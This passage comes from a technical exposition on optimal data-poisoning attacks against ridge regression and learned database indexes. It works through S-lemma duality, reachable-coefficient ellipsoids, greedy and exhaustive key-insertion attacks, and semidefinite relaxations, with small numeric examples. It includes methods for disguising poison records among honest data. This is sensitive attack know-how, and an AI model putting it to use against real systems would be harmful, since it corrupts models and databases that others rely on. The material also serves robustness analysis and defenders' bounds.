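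up to rounding. Dividing by 9 + x₀² shows that the poisoned slope, (9 + x₀y₀)/(9 + x₀²), is at least 0.317. The square is zero when y₀ is −0.732 times x₀, which is the direction of the optimal point.

### Why a single quadratic constraint is enough

Strong duality here is a case of the S-lemma, which Yakubovich proved in 1971 for use in control theory. Pólik and Terlaky (2007) state the lemma as follows in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*. Let f and h be quadratic functions, convex or not, with h negative somewhere. Then either some point has f < 0 and h ≤ 0, or some multiplier μ ≥ 0 makes f + μh nonnegative everywhere, but not both.

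To apply the lemma to the attack, let p be the optimal value and set f(z) = ½z^T H z − p and h(z) = ½z^T D z − η². No allowed z gives an objective value below p, so no z satisfies both f(z) < 0 and h(z) ≤ 0. The lemma then gives a μ for which the Lagrangian is at least p everywhere, so the dual bound at that μ equals p.

Yakubovich's proof uses an older theorem by Dines. If f and h have only quadratic terms, the pairs (f(z), h(z)) form a convex set in the plane, even if neither function is convex. If that set misses the region where f < 0 and h ≤ 0, a straight line separates the two, and the slope of the line gives the multiplier. The argument extends to general quadratic functions by multiplying linear terms by an extra variable and constant terms by its square, which makes every term quadratic.

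In the attack problem, multiplying z by t multiplies both ½z^T H z and ½z^T D z by t², so the pairs of values fill a wedge with its tip at the origin. In the example, the ratio of the two values runs from −0.0759 on one edge to 0.0203 on the other. These two ratios are the eigenvalues, and the best attack lies where an edge meets the budget limit.

With two constraints we get triples instead of pairs, and convexity can fail. Pólik and Terlaky give a counterexample with only two variables and two constraints. They also give a simpler example of the difficulty. The inequalities u² ≥ 1, v² ≥ 1, u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0 together imply uv ≥ 1, but no weighted sum of them and trivially true inequalities proves it. A multiplier certificate is a weighted sum of this kind, so with several constraints a true bound can lack a certificate.

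### All the coefficients an attacker can reach

The eigenvalue formula gives the two ends of the range for one coefficient. The training equation gives more, namely every coefficient vector that one injected point can produce. The poisoned fit β̂ satisfies (K + x₀x₀^T)β̂ = b + y₀x₀. With g = b − Kβ̂, this becomes

x₀(x₀^T β̂ − y₀) = g.

Fix a vector β̂ that the attacker would like to reach. If g is zero, β̂ is the clean fit and the attacker need not do anything. Otherwise x₀ must be parallel to g. Write r for the number x₀^T β̂ − y₀. Then x₀ = g/r and y₀ = β̂^T g/r − r, so r is all that the attacker still has to choose. The energy of the point is

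‖x₀‖² + y₀² = (‖g‖² + (β̂^T g)²)/r² + r² − 2β̂^T g.

It is smallest when r² = √(‖g‖² + (β̂^T g)²), which makes it 2√(‖g‖² + (β̂^T g)²) − 2β̂^T g. That is the price of β̂ in energy. The attacker can afford it if it is at most η², and moving the last term to the other side and squaring turns this condition into

‖g‖² − η²β̂^T g ≤ η⁴/4.

Squaring adds no false solutions, because any β̂ that satisfies the last inequality has β̂^T g ≥ −η²/4, so the side we squared is positive. Since g is linear in β̂, the left-hand side is quadratic, and its quadratic part, β̂^T(K² + η²K)β̂, is positive for every nonzero β̂. The reachable coefficient vectors therefore form a solid ellipsoid.

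For the three points, g = 9 − 9β̂, and the condition with η = 3 reduces to 2β̂² − 3β̂ + 3/4 ≤ 0. The roots of the quadratic are (3 ± √3)/4, or 0.317 and 1.183, which agree with the eigenvalues. At β̂ = 0, g = 9 and the formula gives a minimum squared length of 18 for the injected point. The point (3,−3) has exactly this squared length, so no shorter point brings the slope to zero.

The centre of the ellipsoid has a simple meaning. Let β_r = (K + η²I)^{-1}b, the fit that ridge regression would give if the penalty were larger by η². The centre is halfway between β and β_r. The attacker can reach β_r itself by injecting a point with response 0 and features of length η in the direction of β_r. In the example, β_r is 0.5 and the centre is 0.75. The range of coefficient i is

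½(β + β_r)_i ± (η²/2) √((1 + β^T β_r) · [K^{-1}(K + η²I)^{-1}]_ii),

which gives the same endpoints as the formula of Li and colleagues.

They work out the special case K = I and describe it as the limit of a large sample with independent, standardised features. But K = I requires each feature column to have length 1. If each feature instead has variance 1, K is close to nI. When η² is much smaller than n, the range is then about η²√(1 + ‖β‖²)/n wide, so the influence of one point of fixed size shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For small η, this influence grows as η², because an injected point acts only through products of its own coordinates, whereas the influence of a change to the responses grows as η.

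Other aims are also easy to optimise over the ellipsoid if they depend on the data only through β̂. Getting β̂ as close as possible to a target β* means projecting β* onto the ellipsoid, which is a convex problem. Maximising the clean error is a trust-region problem like the one for responses, with β̂ as the variable. For the three points the clean error is 9(β̂ − 1)², so the best attack is again (2.42, −1.77), with a clean error of 4.2. A stealthier aim is to move one coefficient while disturbing the others as little as possible, for which Li and colleagues use semidefinite relaxations. This aim is also quadratic in β̂, so it is another trust-region problem. In every case, the formulas for r, x₀ and y₀ give the point to inject for the chosen β̂.

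The set of coefficients that injected points can produce is convex, even though the map from points to coefficients is not convex in any useful sense, as the mirror images (3,−3) and (−3,3) show.

### Several points do no more than one longer point

Suppose now that the attacker can inject q points, each of length at most η. Under this limit, the problem reduces to the one already solved, because q points of length at most η reach exactly the same coefficients as one point of length at most √q·η. This holds even though there are q times as many variables and the points interact through K. Li and colleagues leave the design of several points to future work.

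One direction of the proof, given in their paper, replaces a single point with q identical copies, each divided by √q. The sums of x₀x₀^T and y₀x₀ stay the same, so the fit does too, and a point of length √q·η becomes q points of length η.

For the other direction, take any q points u_j = (x_j, y_j), add up the matrices u_j u_j^T to get U, and let β̂ be the resulting fit. Put w = (β̂, −1). The training equation now says that g equals the feature part of Uw. Consider the single point

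u* = Uw / √(w^T U w).

Its inner product with w is √(w^T U w), so u*(u*^T w) = Uw. The single point satisfies the same training equation as the q points did, and therefore gives the same β̂. Its energy is w^T U² w / w^T U w, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of U. That in turn is at most the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the total energy of the q points and no more than qη². (If w^T U w is zero, so is Uw, and the q points had no effect in the first place.)

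Suppose the attacker injects (3, 0) and (2, −2) into the three-point data. The slope becomes 5/22, or about 0.227, and the two points have a total energy of 17. The single point (2.73, −1.93) gives the same slope with an energy of 11.2. The pair's extra 5.8 is wasted because its points lie in different directions. With two points of length 3, the attacker can bring the slope to zero by splitting (3, −3) into two copies of (2.12, −2.12).

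The reachable set for q points is therefore the same ellipsoid with η² replaced by qη². For a rough estimate of what a realistic attacker could do, suppose that ten uncorrelated features and a response all have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the regression explains half of the variance, so that ‖β‖² = 0.5. A typical record then has an energy of 11. An attacker who adds 5% more records, each with an energy of at most 11, can move a coefficient of 0.2 to anywhere between −0.09 and 0.42. This is enough to reverse its sign or double it, and the range doesn't depend on the number of original records.

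The reduction assumes a summed loss. With an averaged loss, q copies shrink the coefficients slightly more than one long point does, because the effective penalty grows with the number of records. For a fixed q, the attacker can correct for this by using the larger penalty in K.

### The published experiments

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Linear Regression*, a short workshop version of the work, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) test the formula on random data with 20 records and 10 features. They attack the fourth coefficient with budgets up to 10 and compare the result with the best of 10,000 random points, each scaled to use the whole budget. The optimal point is clearly better at both raising and lowering the coefficient's magnitude.

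They regard the random search as a kind of exhaustive search and take its failure to do better as further proof of optimality. Like the random alterations in Solla and Royset's experiment, this is a weak baseline, because with 11 coordinates the closest of 10,000 random directions is typically still about 26 degrees from the best one. The proof establishes optimality without any experiment. In his dissertation, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Li (2021) gives this as a reason to start with simple models, because in deep learning experiments can show that an attack works, but nobody knows whether it is the best one.

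The real data in both papers are 536 records of Istanbul Stock Exchange returns from June 2009 to February 2011. The regression predicts these returns from seven international indexes. In the workshop paper, the attacker lowers the fourth coefficient with a budget of 0.2 and shrinks the fifth towards zero with a budget of 0.1. In the journal version, the attacker makes the fourth coefficient large with a budget of 0.2. Each time, a single point changes the coefficient greatly, and far more than the best of 10,000 random points does. The results appear only in bar charts, so the exact changes are hard to state. The attack on the fourth coefficient also shifts the sixth and seventh considerably, which led Li and colleagues to look for a stealthier version.

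Although the influence of a point should fall as 1/n, one record in 537 can do this, probably because the indexes move together. Li and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that the smallest singular value of the feature matrix is 0.053, so in one direction of feature space the 536 original records have a combined energy of 0.053², or about 0.0028. The injected point may have an energy of 0.04, 14 times as much, so it can easily outweigh them in that direction. A defender could look for this weakness before any attack, since it depends only on the features.

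A point of length 0.2 stands out in a scatter plot of these data, so Li and colleagues split it into 16 copies of length 0.05, about 3% of the sample, which lie among the honest records. The fit is the same as with the single point. By the reduction above, no other 16 points of that length could have moved the coefficient further, so the disguise doesn't weaken the attack, though it requires the attacker to add more records. Sixteen identical records might look suspicious, but the attacker can reverse the signs of both the features and the response in some of them without changing the fit.

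### Where the exact solution stops

The exact solution assumes that the attacker can scale a point as a whole and that only one limit applies to its size. Three common features of real regressions interfere with these assumptions.

Most regressions have an intercept, which acts as a feature that equals 1 in every record. The attacker cannot change that entry, so a point is no longer equivalent to its mirror image or to a set of scaled-down copies. If we fit the three points with an intercept, injecting (2.42, −1.77) changes the slope to −1.17, while injecting the mirror image (−2.42, 1.77) gives 0.03. Replacing the first of these points with two copies, each divided by √2, gives 0.76, so splitting a point to disguise it can undo most of the attack. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, a 2015 paper on how few training points make a linear learner adopt a chosen model, also gives separate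 results for models with and without an intercept.

Much of the theory holds again if the limit applies to distance from the mean of the data instead of the origin. With an unpenalised intercept, the slopes depend only on deviations from the mean. One new point shifts the mean slightly, so it has the same effect as a point with n/(n + 1) times the energy in a model without an intercept. An attacker with an even number of points can keep the mean fixed by placing them in opposite pairs around it. The reachable slopes then form exactly the ellipsoid for energy qη², computed from the centred data, because shifting the mean could only reduce the points' effect.

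The attacker may also be unable to choose the response, for example because the system records it independently or it must be 0 or 1. An exact solution still exists for one point. The objective is again a ratio of quadratics, but it now has linear terms and depends only on the features. Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A convex optimization approach for minimizing the ratio of indefinite quadratic functions*, prove that such problems have an exact semidefinite reformulation under a mild condition. Pólik and Terlaky note that the S-lemma still holds when linear equations are added, which covers both a fixed response and a fixed intercept entry. Separate limits on the length of the features and the size of the response are no harder to handle, because the change in a coefficient is linear in y₀, so the best response is at its limit. But the eigenvalue formula and the reduction from q points to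 one no longer apply, the latter because merging q copies of a point would multiply its response by √q.

Separate limits on each coordinate are natural when every feature has a plausible range, and Jagielski and colleagues use them. With m features, these limits give m + 1 quadratic constraints, one for each coordinate. The S-lemma covers only one constraint, so it no longer guarantees an exact solution. Beck and Teboulle apply a semidefinite relaxation to ratios of this kind. In their simulations on random fitting problems with box limits, the relaxation tended to find the exact optimum. They do not prove that it always does, so the attacker or defender has to check whether it was exact for each data set.

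The ellipsoid still gives a quick dual bound. A box whose coordinates run from −c to c lies inside a ball of radius c√(m + 1), so injecting q points from the box cannot move the fitted coefficients outside the ellipsoid for energy q(m + 1)c². In the introductory example, the attacker can inject one point with both coordinates between −4 and 4, so the energy is at most 32 and the ellipsoid bound on the slope is −0.310. The best attack, (4, −4), reaches −0.28, which leaves a gap of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for the crude relaxation in that example. The bound gets looser with more features, because the ball allows the attacker to put all the energy into one coordinate, while the box would force him to spread it over m + 1.

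## Fitting a line to ranks: proofs checked by exhaustive search

For one kind of regression, the best single injection is known for every data set, even when the attacker can only add points within the range of the honest data. This kind of regression, which some databases use to find records, has one feature and an intercept, and it predicts the rank of each feature value among all the others. The attacker chooses only the feature value of each added point, because that value determines its rank.

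### How an index becomes a regression

A database keeps records sorted by a key, such as a customer number, and uses an index to find the position of any given key. In *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017) observed that an index is a model that maps keys to positions, and proposed learning this model from the data. The simplest version fits a line to the pairs (key, rank), where the rank is the key's position in the sorted order. To find a record, the database computes the predicted rank and searches outwards from there, so a larger error means a longer search. A typical learned index contains thousands of these lines, each covering a short run of consecutive keys, and another model that picks the right line.

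For example, the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39 have ranks 1 to 7. The line fitted to them predicts a rank of 0.73 plus 0.151 times the key. For key 19, whose true rank is 4, it predicts 3.6. The mean squared error over the seven keys is 0.128.

If someone adds the key 12, it takes rank 3, and the ranks of 13 and every later key increase by one. A single new key can therefore change the responses of many honest points, which doesn't happen in ordinary regression. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) were the first to study poisoning in this setting, in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. They point out that attacks that set the response freely, like those of Jagielski and colleagues, don't work here. On a ten-key example, such an attack would inject the key 40 with rank 1, but 40 would be the largest of the eleven keys, so its rank would be 11.

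The attacker adds up to q unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest legitimate keys to maximise the refitted line's mean squared error on the poisoned data, including the poison keys. Clean error would instead compare predictions with the old ranks, which are no longer correct after the attack because the records have moved. Using the error on the poisoned data also makes the problem simpler, since training minimises the same quantity that the attacker maximises.

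Kornaropoulos and colleagues add keys greedily, each time choosing the one that raises the error most. On evenly distributed keys, adding up to 15% more keys raised the error of a single line by a factor of up to 100. On 5,300 distinct salaries of county employees in Miami, adding 5% to 20% more keys raised the error of a two-level index by a factor of 4 to 24. They report that the greedy attack matched a brute-force search on every data set where they compared the two, but they had no proof that it always would.

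### The best single key

In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Atsuki Sato, Martin Aumüller and Yusuke Matsui prove that the greedy attack is optimal for one key but not for several. (The cumulative distribution function in the title is the curve of ranks against keys.) Their proof starts from the error of the fitted line,

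E = Var(r) − Cov(x, r)² / Var(x),

where x stands for the keys and r for the ranks. Suppose the attacker slides a poison key along the gap between two neighbouring legitimate keys. No rank changes, so Var(r) stays the same and only the other two terms move. The derivative of E with respect to the poison key has the same sign as the key's predicted rank minus its actual rank. If the prediction is too low, moving the key to the right brings it closer to the line and reduces the error. If the prediction is too high, moving it to the right increases the error.

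Sato and colleagues prove that the error within a gap is highest at one of the ends, next to a legitimate key. This needs proof because the line also shifts as the key moves, so the error could in principle rise and fall several times. They write the sign of the error's derivative as the sign of a function g, and show that the slope of g is a positive multiple of the covariance between the *other* keys and their ranks. Larger keys always have larger ranks, so this covariance is positive and g only increases. It can therefore cross zero at most once, from negative to positive, so the error can fall and then rise but not the reverse.

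In the gap between 19 and 32, for example, the error is 0.154 with a poison key at 20, 0.068 with one at 25, and 0.204 with one at 31. The error at 25 is lower than before the attack, so a badly placed poison key can make the index more accurate.

The error in each gap is largest at one of its two ends, so the attacker only needs to check those. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had already shown how to do this in time proportional to the number of keys. They conjectured that the error is convex within each gap. Nobody has proved that, but the weaker property is enough to make their single-key attack optimal. For the seven keys, the attack picks 12 and raises the error from 0.128 to 0.298.

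### Several keys at once

With two insertions, the greedy attack adds 12 and then 10, which brings the error to 0.560. The best pair, 37 and 38, gives 0.602, so greedy falls 7% short. The mistake comes from a near tie in the first step, where 12 gives an error of 0.2984 and 37 gives 0.2978. If greedy had chosen 37, it could have added 38 next and reached the optimum.

The structure of the best attack, however, generalises to several keys. Every poison key in an optimal attack is next to a legitimate key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other poison keys. To prove this, Sato and colleagues consider sliding a block of consecutive poison keys that has free space on both sides. By the same argument as for one key, shifting the whole block in at least one direction raises the error, so an attack containing such a block cannot be optimal.

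An attack is then described by how many poison keys sit directly to the left and right of each legitimate key. For n legitimate keys and up to q insertions, this leaves at most C(2n − 2 + q, q) possibilities. With the seven keys and two insertions that is 91, compared with 497 ways of choosing up to two of the 31 free numbers. A computer can check the roughly 88 million possibilities for 50 keys and five insertions one by one, but exhaustive search is infeasible for 1,000 keys and 100 insertions.

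### An upper bound in two steps

For larger problems, Sato and colleagues compute a dual bound by making the attacker stronger in two ways.

In the first step, the attacker may repeat poison keys and duplicate legitimate ones. Copies of a key take consecutive ranks. The optimal attack under this relaxation always uses the whole budget and makes every poison key a copy of a legitimate one. In the example, the best choice is two extra copies of 36, which gives an error of 0.659.

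This relaxed problem still has many solutions to compare, because the attacker can divide the copies among the keys in any way. The second step changes the order of events. In reality, the attacker picks the keys and the database then fits the line. Suppose instead that the database must commit to a slope β first, and the attacker responds to it, after which the database can still adjust the intercept. The attacker gains from moving second, or at least loses nothing, so

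max over attacks of (min over β of error) ≤ min over β of (max over attacks of error).

The right-hand side is much easier to compute, because the best attack against a fixed positive slope has a simple form. Consider two poison keys placed on different legitimate keys k_i < k_j. The attacker could move the first onto k_j or the second onto k_i. The effects of these two moves on the summed squared error add up to

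2β(k_j − k_i) [1 − β(k_j − k_i)/(n + q)].

If the line rises by less than n + q ranks between the smallest and largest key, this sum is positive for every pair, so at least one of the moves increases the error. The best attack therefore puts all the copies on a single key. If the line is steeper, a similar argument shows that the best attack uses only the smallest and largest keys.

That leaves roughly n + q candidate attacks. For each, the error is a convex quadratic function of β. The maximum of these curves at each β is the error under the attacker's best response, and the minimum of this upper envelope is the bound. Finding it takes time roughly proportional to n + q, with an extra logarithmic factor in the exact version. For the seven keys, the minimum is at β = 0.191, where either two copies of 13 or two copies of 36 gives an error of 0.660. One copy of each would give only 0.41.

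The example now has four values in ascending order:

| | Poison keys | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy attack | 12, 10 | 0.560 |
| Optimal attack | 37, 38 | 0.602 |
| Optimum with duplicates allowed | 36, 36 | 0.659 |
| Bound after changing the order | – | 0.660 |

Nearly all the looseness in this bound comes from allowing duplicates. The keys are crowded, with seven of them among 38 whole numbers, so two extra copies of 36 do noticeably more damage than two distinct numbers beside a key. If the keys were millions apart, the numbers next to 36 would do almost as much damage as 36 itself, so allowing duplicates would add little looseness and most of it would come from changing the order. Sato and colleagues find the same pattern in their experiments.

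### How close the attack and the bound come

In the small experiments, Sato and colleagues used sets of 50 keys and up to five insertions. Three of the six data sources were artificial (uniform, normal and exponential), and the other three came from a standard benchmark for learned indexes. In all 3,000 cases, they found the optimum by checking every attack that the structural theorem does not rule out. The greedy attack reached at least 0.933 times the optimum, and the bound was at most 1.092 times the optimum.

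In the seven-key example, the bound is 18% above the greedy attack. Without the exhaustive search, we couldn't tell whether to look for a better attack or a better bound. The search finds the exact optimum, which is 0.042 above the greedy attack and 0.058 below the bound. But the search relies on the structural theorem to shorten its list of candidate attacks, so it isn't an independent check on that theorem.

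The main large experiments used 1,000 keys and added up to 20% more. The true optimum in these experiments is unknown, but the bound averaged 1.03 times the greedy error and never exceeded 1.25 times, with the widest gaps on uniform and normal data. When Sato and colleagues varied the number of keys, the greedy error fell to 0.64 of the bound in the worst case, making the bound about 1.56 times the greedy error, but the average ratio of greedy error to bound stayed above 0.91. The bound also became looser when legitimate keys took up more than about a tenth of the available numbers, but the real data sets in the study were sparser than that.

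A defender can use the bound to decide how many new keys an index can accept before it needs rebuilding. If the index can tolerate a tenfold increase in squared error, insertions are safe as long as the bound stays below that level. The guarantee also covers honest insertions within the existing key range. The safe number can be small, since 4% poison keys raised the error up to tenfold in some experiments. Poison keys are hard to filter out because they sit right next to legitimate ones and don't look like outliers.

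Poisoning slows lookups much less than it increases squared error. With 20% poison keys, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long, while randomly chosen keys made almost no difference. The search in these tests widens its steps exponentially, so the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the error. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) also cites an earlier evaluation by Bachfischer and colleagues that found limited sensitivity to some poisoning attacks, although that evaluation used mostly small and synthetic data sets.

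### Segment plus endpoint

The simple form of the best response to a fixed slope led to a better attack than greedy, called "segment plus endpoint". It uses at most three blocks of poison keys: one beside the smallest legitimate key, one beside the largest and one in between. A block can run across legitimate keys, skipping the numbers they occupy. The optimal pair 37 and 38 has this form, with a single block beside the largest legitimate key.

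In all 3,000 small cases, the best attack of this form matched the optimum. In 3,000 larger cases, it was never worse than the greedy attack and caused up to 1.16 times as much error, so part of the gap between greedy and the bound exists because greedy is not optimal. Finding the best attack of this form exactly took more than 10,000 times as long as running greedy. A heuristic that took about 20 times as long as greedy caused at least 0.99996 times as much error as that best attack.

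Sato and colleagues had to construct special key sets to make the segment plus endpoint attack miss the optimum. One contains the numbers 0 to 16 and 48 to 64, except for 1, 8, 56 and 63. The best pair of insertions is 8 and 56, but these fall in two separate interior blocks and the attack can use only one. Its best alternative is 1 and 8, which gives a mean squared error of 8.63, slightly below the optimal 8.72. They also found a key set on which both greedy and segment plus endpoint miss the optimum, so taking the better of the two does not guarantee an optimal attack either. They conjecture that segment plus endpoint is always optimal if duplicates are allowed, and they know of no counterexample.

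### When the largest error matters

Some learned indexes limit the largest error instead of the average one. The PGM-index, for example, covers the sorted keys with as few line segments as possible while keeping every predicted rank within a fixed distance of the true one. In *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) first consider an attacker who wants to maximise the largest error of a single line. They prove that, if duplicates are allowed, some optimal attack inserts only copies of one legitimate key. Trying each key in turn therefore solves the relaxed problem exactly, without changing the order of moves.

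They compared this bound with the best attack that uses a single run of consecutive numbers, again skipping legitimate keys. The two were equal in 8,994 of 9,000 cases, which proves those attacks were optimal. In the other six, they differed by at most 0.87 ranks. These cases had 100 keys and up to 20 insertions. An exhaustive search would have had to check up to about 10^28 attacks, so a tight relaxation can certify optimality even when enumeration is infeasible.

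The evidence is weaker for attacks on the whole index, which aim to make it use more segments and so more memory. Adding 10% more keys multiplied the number of segments by 120 on the worst-affected data set and by 1.46 to 24.5 on the others. Each new key can add at most one segment, but for a data set of 800 million keys this allows about 80 million segments. A bound tailored to the data lowers the limit to 1.23 million, compared with 670,000 for the attack. Nobody has computed the true optimum for these data, but the tailored bound was at most 1.92 times what the attack achieved across all the data sets in this comparison, so the attack did at least 52% as well as the best possible one.

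### Why the proof needs ranks

The proof for a single key under squared error depends on the fact that ranks rise with keys. In an ordinary regression, the covariance of the other points can also be zero or negative, and the most damaging position for a poison point can then be inside a gap. Take two honest points, (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and let the attacker add (p, 1) with p between −1 and 1. If the line is refitted with an intercept, its summed squared error is 2/(3 + p²). This is largest at p = 0, halfway between the honest points, so checking only the ends of the gap would miss the best attack.

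In ordinary regression, an attacker can often choose the response as well, which adds a second dimension to the search. With several features, the points have no single order, so there are no gaps between neighbours and no short list of positions to check. If the attacker wants to maximise clean error or move a coefficient, attack and training have different objectives, so the max–min step above doesn't apply as it stands. Even for learned indexes, the results under squared error cover only individual fitted lines, not the whole hierarchy of models.

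## Semidefinite relaxations and edits to existing features

An attacker who moves one coefficient usually moves others too, and those side effects can give the attack away. Li and colleagues therefore look for an injected point that changes coefficient i and leaves the rest nearly alone. The attacker minimises

½ Σ_{j≠i} (β̂_j − β_j)² + (w/2) β̂_i²,

again with ‖x₀‖² + y₀² ≤ η². A positive weight w shrinks the coefficient towards zero, and a negative weight makes it large.

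For a small example, suppose we add three records to the three points, (1,1), (2,2) and (2,2), whose features belong to a second variable. Each record is zero in the variable it doesn't use. Then K = 9I and both coefficients are 1. With η = 3, the ellipsoid of reachable coefficients is a disc with centre (0.75, 0.75) and radius 0.5. An attacker who cares only about the first coefficient can lower it to 0.25, but the second then falls to 0.75. With w = 1, the best compromise is (0.28, 0.91). If the second coefficient must stay at exactly 1, the first can still fall to 0.317, so perfect stealth reduces the attack's effect on the first coefficient by only about a tenth.

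### From a ratio to a quartic

Li and colleagues don't use the ellipsoid. They start from the poisoned coefficients as a function of the injected point, which is a ratio of quadratics, so the squared changes are ratios of quartics (polynomials of degree four). The rescaling from the one-coefficient case removes the denominator here as well. Write z_x and z_y for the feature and response parts of the rescaled point z, and let t = z_y − z_x^T β. Then

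β̂ = β + t K^{-1}z_x, subject to ‖z‖² + η² z_x^T K^{-1}z_x ≤ η².

Each coefficient is now quadratic in z, so the objective is a quartic. A linear change of variables turns the constraint into a ball. A quartic over a ball can have many local optima, and the S-lemma doesn't cover quartics, so Li and colleagues use a general method for optimising polynomials.

### Lasserre's hierarchy

The method replaces a polynomial problem with a sequence of semidefinite programs, each larger and at least as tight as the one before. The original three points with η = 3 are enough to show how it works. Write p and q for z_x and z_y. The poisoned slope is 1 + p(q − p)/9 and the budget is 2p² + q² ≤ 9. To make the feature look irrelevant, the attacker minimises the square of the slope:

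1 + (2/9)(pq − p²) + (1/81)(p²q² − 2p³q + p⁴).

The relaxation first replaces every product of variables with a new variable, such as m_pq for pq and m_pp for p². This makes the objective linear, but the new variables are no longer related to each other, so a solver could set m_pp to −100 even though p² cannot be negative.

The second step restores part of the connection between the new variables and the products they replace. The vector v = (1, p, q, p², pq, q²) lists the products up to degree two. For any real p and q, the 6 × 6 matrix vv^T has no negative eigenvalues. Replacing the products in vv^T with the new variables gives the moment matrix, which the relaxation also requires to have no negative eigenvalues. Among other things, this forces m_pp ≥ m_p², the convex half of the equation m_pp = p².

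The budget also gives a matrix condition. For any allowed attack, 9 − 2p² − q² is nonnegative, so multiplying it by the 3 × 3 matrix of products of (1, p, q) gives another matrix without negative eigenvalues. Writing this matrix in terms of the new variables gives the localizing matrix, which the relaxation also requires to have no negative eigenvalues.

Every allowed attack satisfies all these conditions and the attacker is minimising, so the optimum of the semidefinite program is a lower bound on the squared slope. The conditions also admit random mixtures of attacks, with m_pq as the average of pq over the mixture, which is why these variables are called moments. Including mixtures does not loosen the bound, because a mixture's average squared slope cannot be lower than the smallest squared slope among its attacks. Any looseness comes from pseudo-moments, values that satisfy the conditions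 although no mixture of allowed attacks produces them.

At order N, the relaxation lists all products up to degree N, so raising N adds conditions and rules out more pseudo-moments. The floor never falls as N rises, and over a ball it converges to the true optimum. Lasserre (2025), in *Rank conditions for exactness of semidefinite relaxations in polynomial optimization*, notes that the floor generically reaches the optimum at some finite order, but nobody knows in advance which one. *GloptiPoly 3* (Henrion, Lasserre and Löfberg, 2008), the manual for software that builds these relaxations, gives an example with three variables and several constraints. Orders 1 to 4 give floors of −6.0000, −5.6922, −4.0684 and −4.0000, while the main matrix grows from 4 to 35 rows. The software could certify only the last value as optimal.

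### Reading the rank

The solver returns only a lower bound, but the rank of the moment matrix can show whether some attack reaches it. The matrix for a single attack is vv^T, which has rank one, and the matrix for a mixture of r different attacks has rank r if the list of products is long enough to tell them apart. If the constraints are quadratic and the matrix has the same rank r at orders N and N − 1, a theorem by Curto and Fialkow shows that the pseudo-moments are true averages over r allowed points. All r points are then global optima, and the relaxation is exact.

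On the three points, the order-2 relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.100, which is 0.317², the square of the lowest reachable slope. The rank is 2 at both orders because the best point, (2.42, −1.77), has a mirror image, (−2.42, 1.77), that does equally well. Both p and q average zero over these two points, so using the averages as the attack would inject (0, 0) and change nothing. Recovering the two points requires the whole matrix and a procedure that Li and colleagues take from Henrion and Lasserre. The GloptiPoly manual shows the same effect on a standard test function with two mirror-image minima.

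Equal ranks are sufficient but not necessary for exactness, so later work has looked for tests that succeed more often. *Certifying Convergence of Lasserre's Hierarchy via Flat Truncation* (2011) proves that a weaker condition, which compares ranks within a lower-degree part of the matrix, generically detects convergence. Lasserre gives a test that needs only one matrix. For a quartic objective and a quadratic constraint, this test applies from order 3, where a rank of at most 3 proves exactness.

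### Why order 2 is enough here

In their experiments, Li and colleagues always reached a global optimum at relaxation order 2 or 3. The ellipsoid of reachable coefficients explains this result, though they treat it as an empirical finding.

In terms of β̂, the stealthy attacker has a trust-region problem, which is convex if w is positive and has no duality gap even if w is negative. Some multiplier μ ≥ 0 therefore satisfies

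objective − optimum = (sum of squares) + μE, with E = η⁴/4 − ‖g‖² + η²β̂^T g,

where g = b − Kβ̂ as before, and E is nonnegative exactly on the ellipsoid. Substituting β̂ = β + tK^{-1}z_x turns E into

E = t²(η² − ‖z‖² − η² z_x^T K^{-1}z_x) + (η²/2 − t z_y)².

The bracket after t² is the unused budget, so E is a square times the unused budget, plus another square, and no term has degree above four. The order-2 relaxation makes every expression of this form nonnegative, so the relaxation's lower bound equals the optimum for every data set, budget and weight.

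Order 3 can then only help with recognising the optimum or with numerical accuracy. The rank condition in the preprint by Li and colleagues is stricter because it also depends on the degree of the objective. At order 2 it requires rank one, so it fails if the solver returns a mixture of two mirror images. No rank test of this kind works if the solver returns a mixture of infinitely many optimal points. This can happen when the target lies inside the ellipsoid, because the attacker then does not need the whole budget and many points produce the same coefficients.

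Solving the problem as a quartic also takes a lot of computation. With seven features, the order-2 moment matrix has 45 rows and the program has 494 new variables. With 100 features, the matrix has 5,253 rows and the program has about 4.8 million new variables. The same 100-feature problem in coefficient space has 100 variables and one multiplier.

The hierarchy is more useful where the ellipsoid is unavailable. Li and colleagues point out that it also handles a limit on each coordinate of the injected point, or on the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, because these limits can be written as polynomial inequalities. Order 2 of the hierarchy may not be enough in those cases.

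### Stealthy attacks on stock returns

Li and colleagues tested the method on the Istanbul returns with budgets up to 2. They compared it with the best of 10,000 random points and with projected gradient descent, which takes a step downhill and then moves back to the nearest allowed point. They ran gradient descent from 100 random starts.

In the first test, the attacker enlarged the fourth coefficient (w = −1). The relaxation did much better than random search and the average gradient run, and it left the other coefficients almost unchanged. The best of the 100 gradient runs came close, but only the relaxation proved that its attack was optimal.

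In the second test the attacker shrank the sixth coefficient (w = 1). Up to a budget of about 0.7, gradient descent and the relaxation did about equally well. Beyond that, the average gradient descent result got worse as the budget grew. An optimal attack cannot get worse with a larger budget, since the attacker can leave some of it unused, so many runs must have failed to find the optimum. Li and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to end on the boundary of the allowed set. At a budget of 1, the relaxation brought the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others unchanged. The objective is a sum of squares and reached zero, its lowest possible value, so no semidefinite certificate is needed to show that this attack is optimal.

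### Editing the features by a rank-one matrix

In the rank-one attack of Li and colleagues, the attacker replaces X with X + cd^T and leaves the responses unchanged. The vector c has one entry per record, d has one per feature, and ‖c‖‖d‖ ≤ η. The attacker can delete a record, for example, by choosing c to select its row and d to cancel its features. To delete a feature, the attacker chooses d to select its column and c to cancel the values in it.

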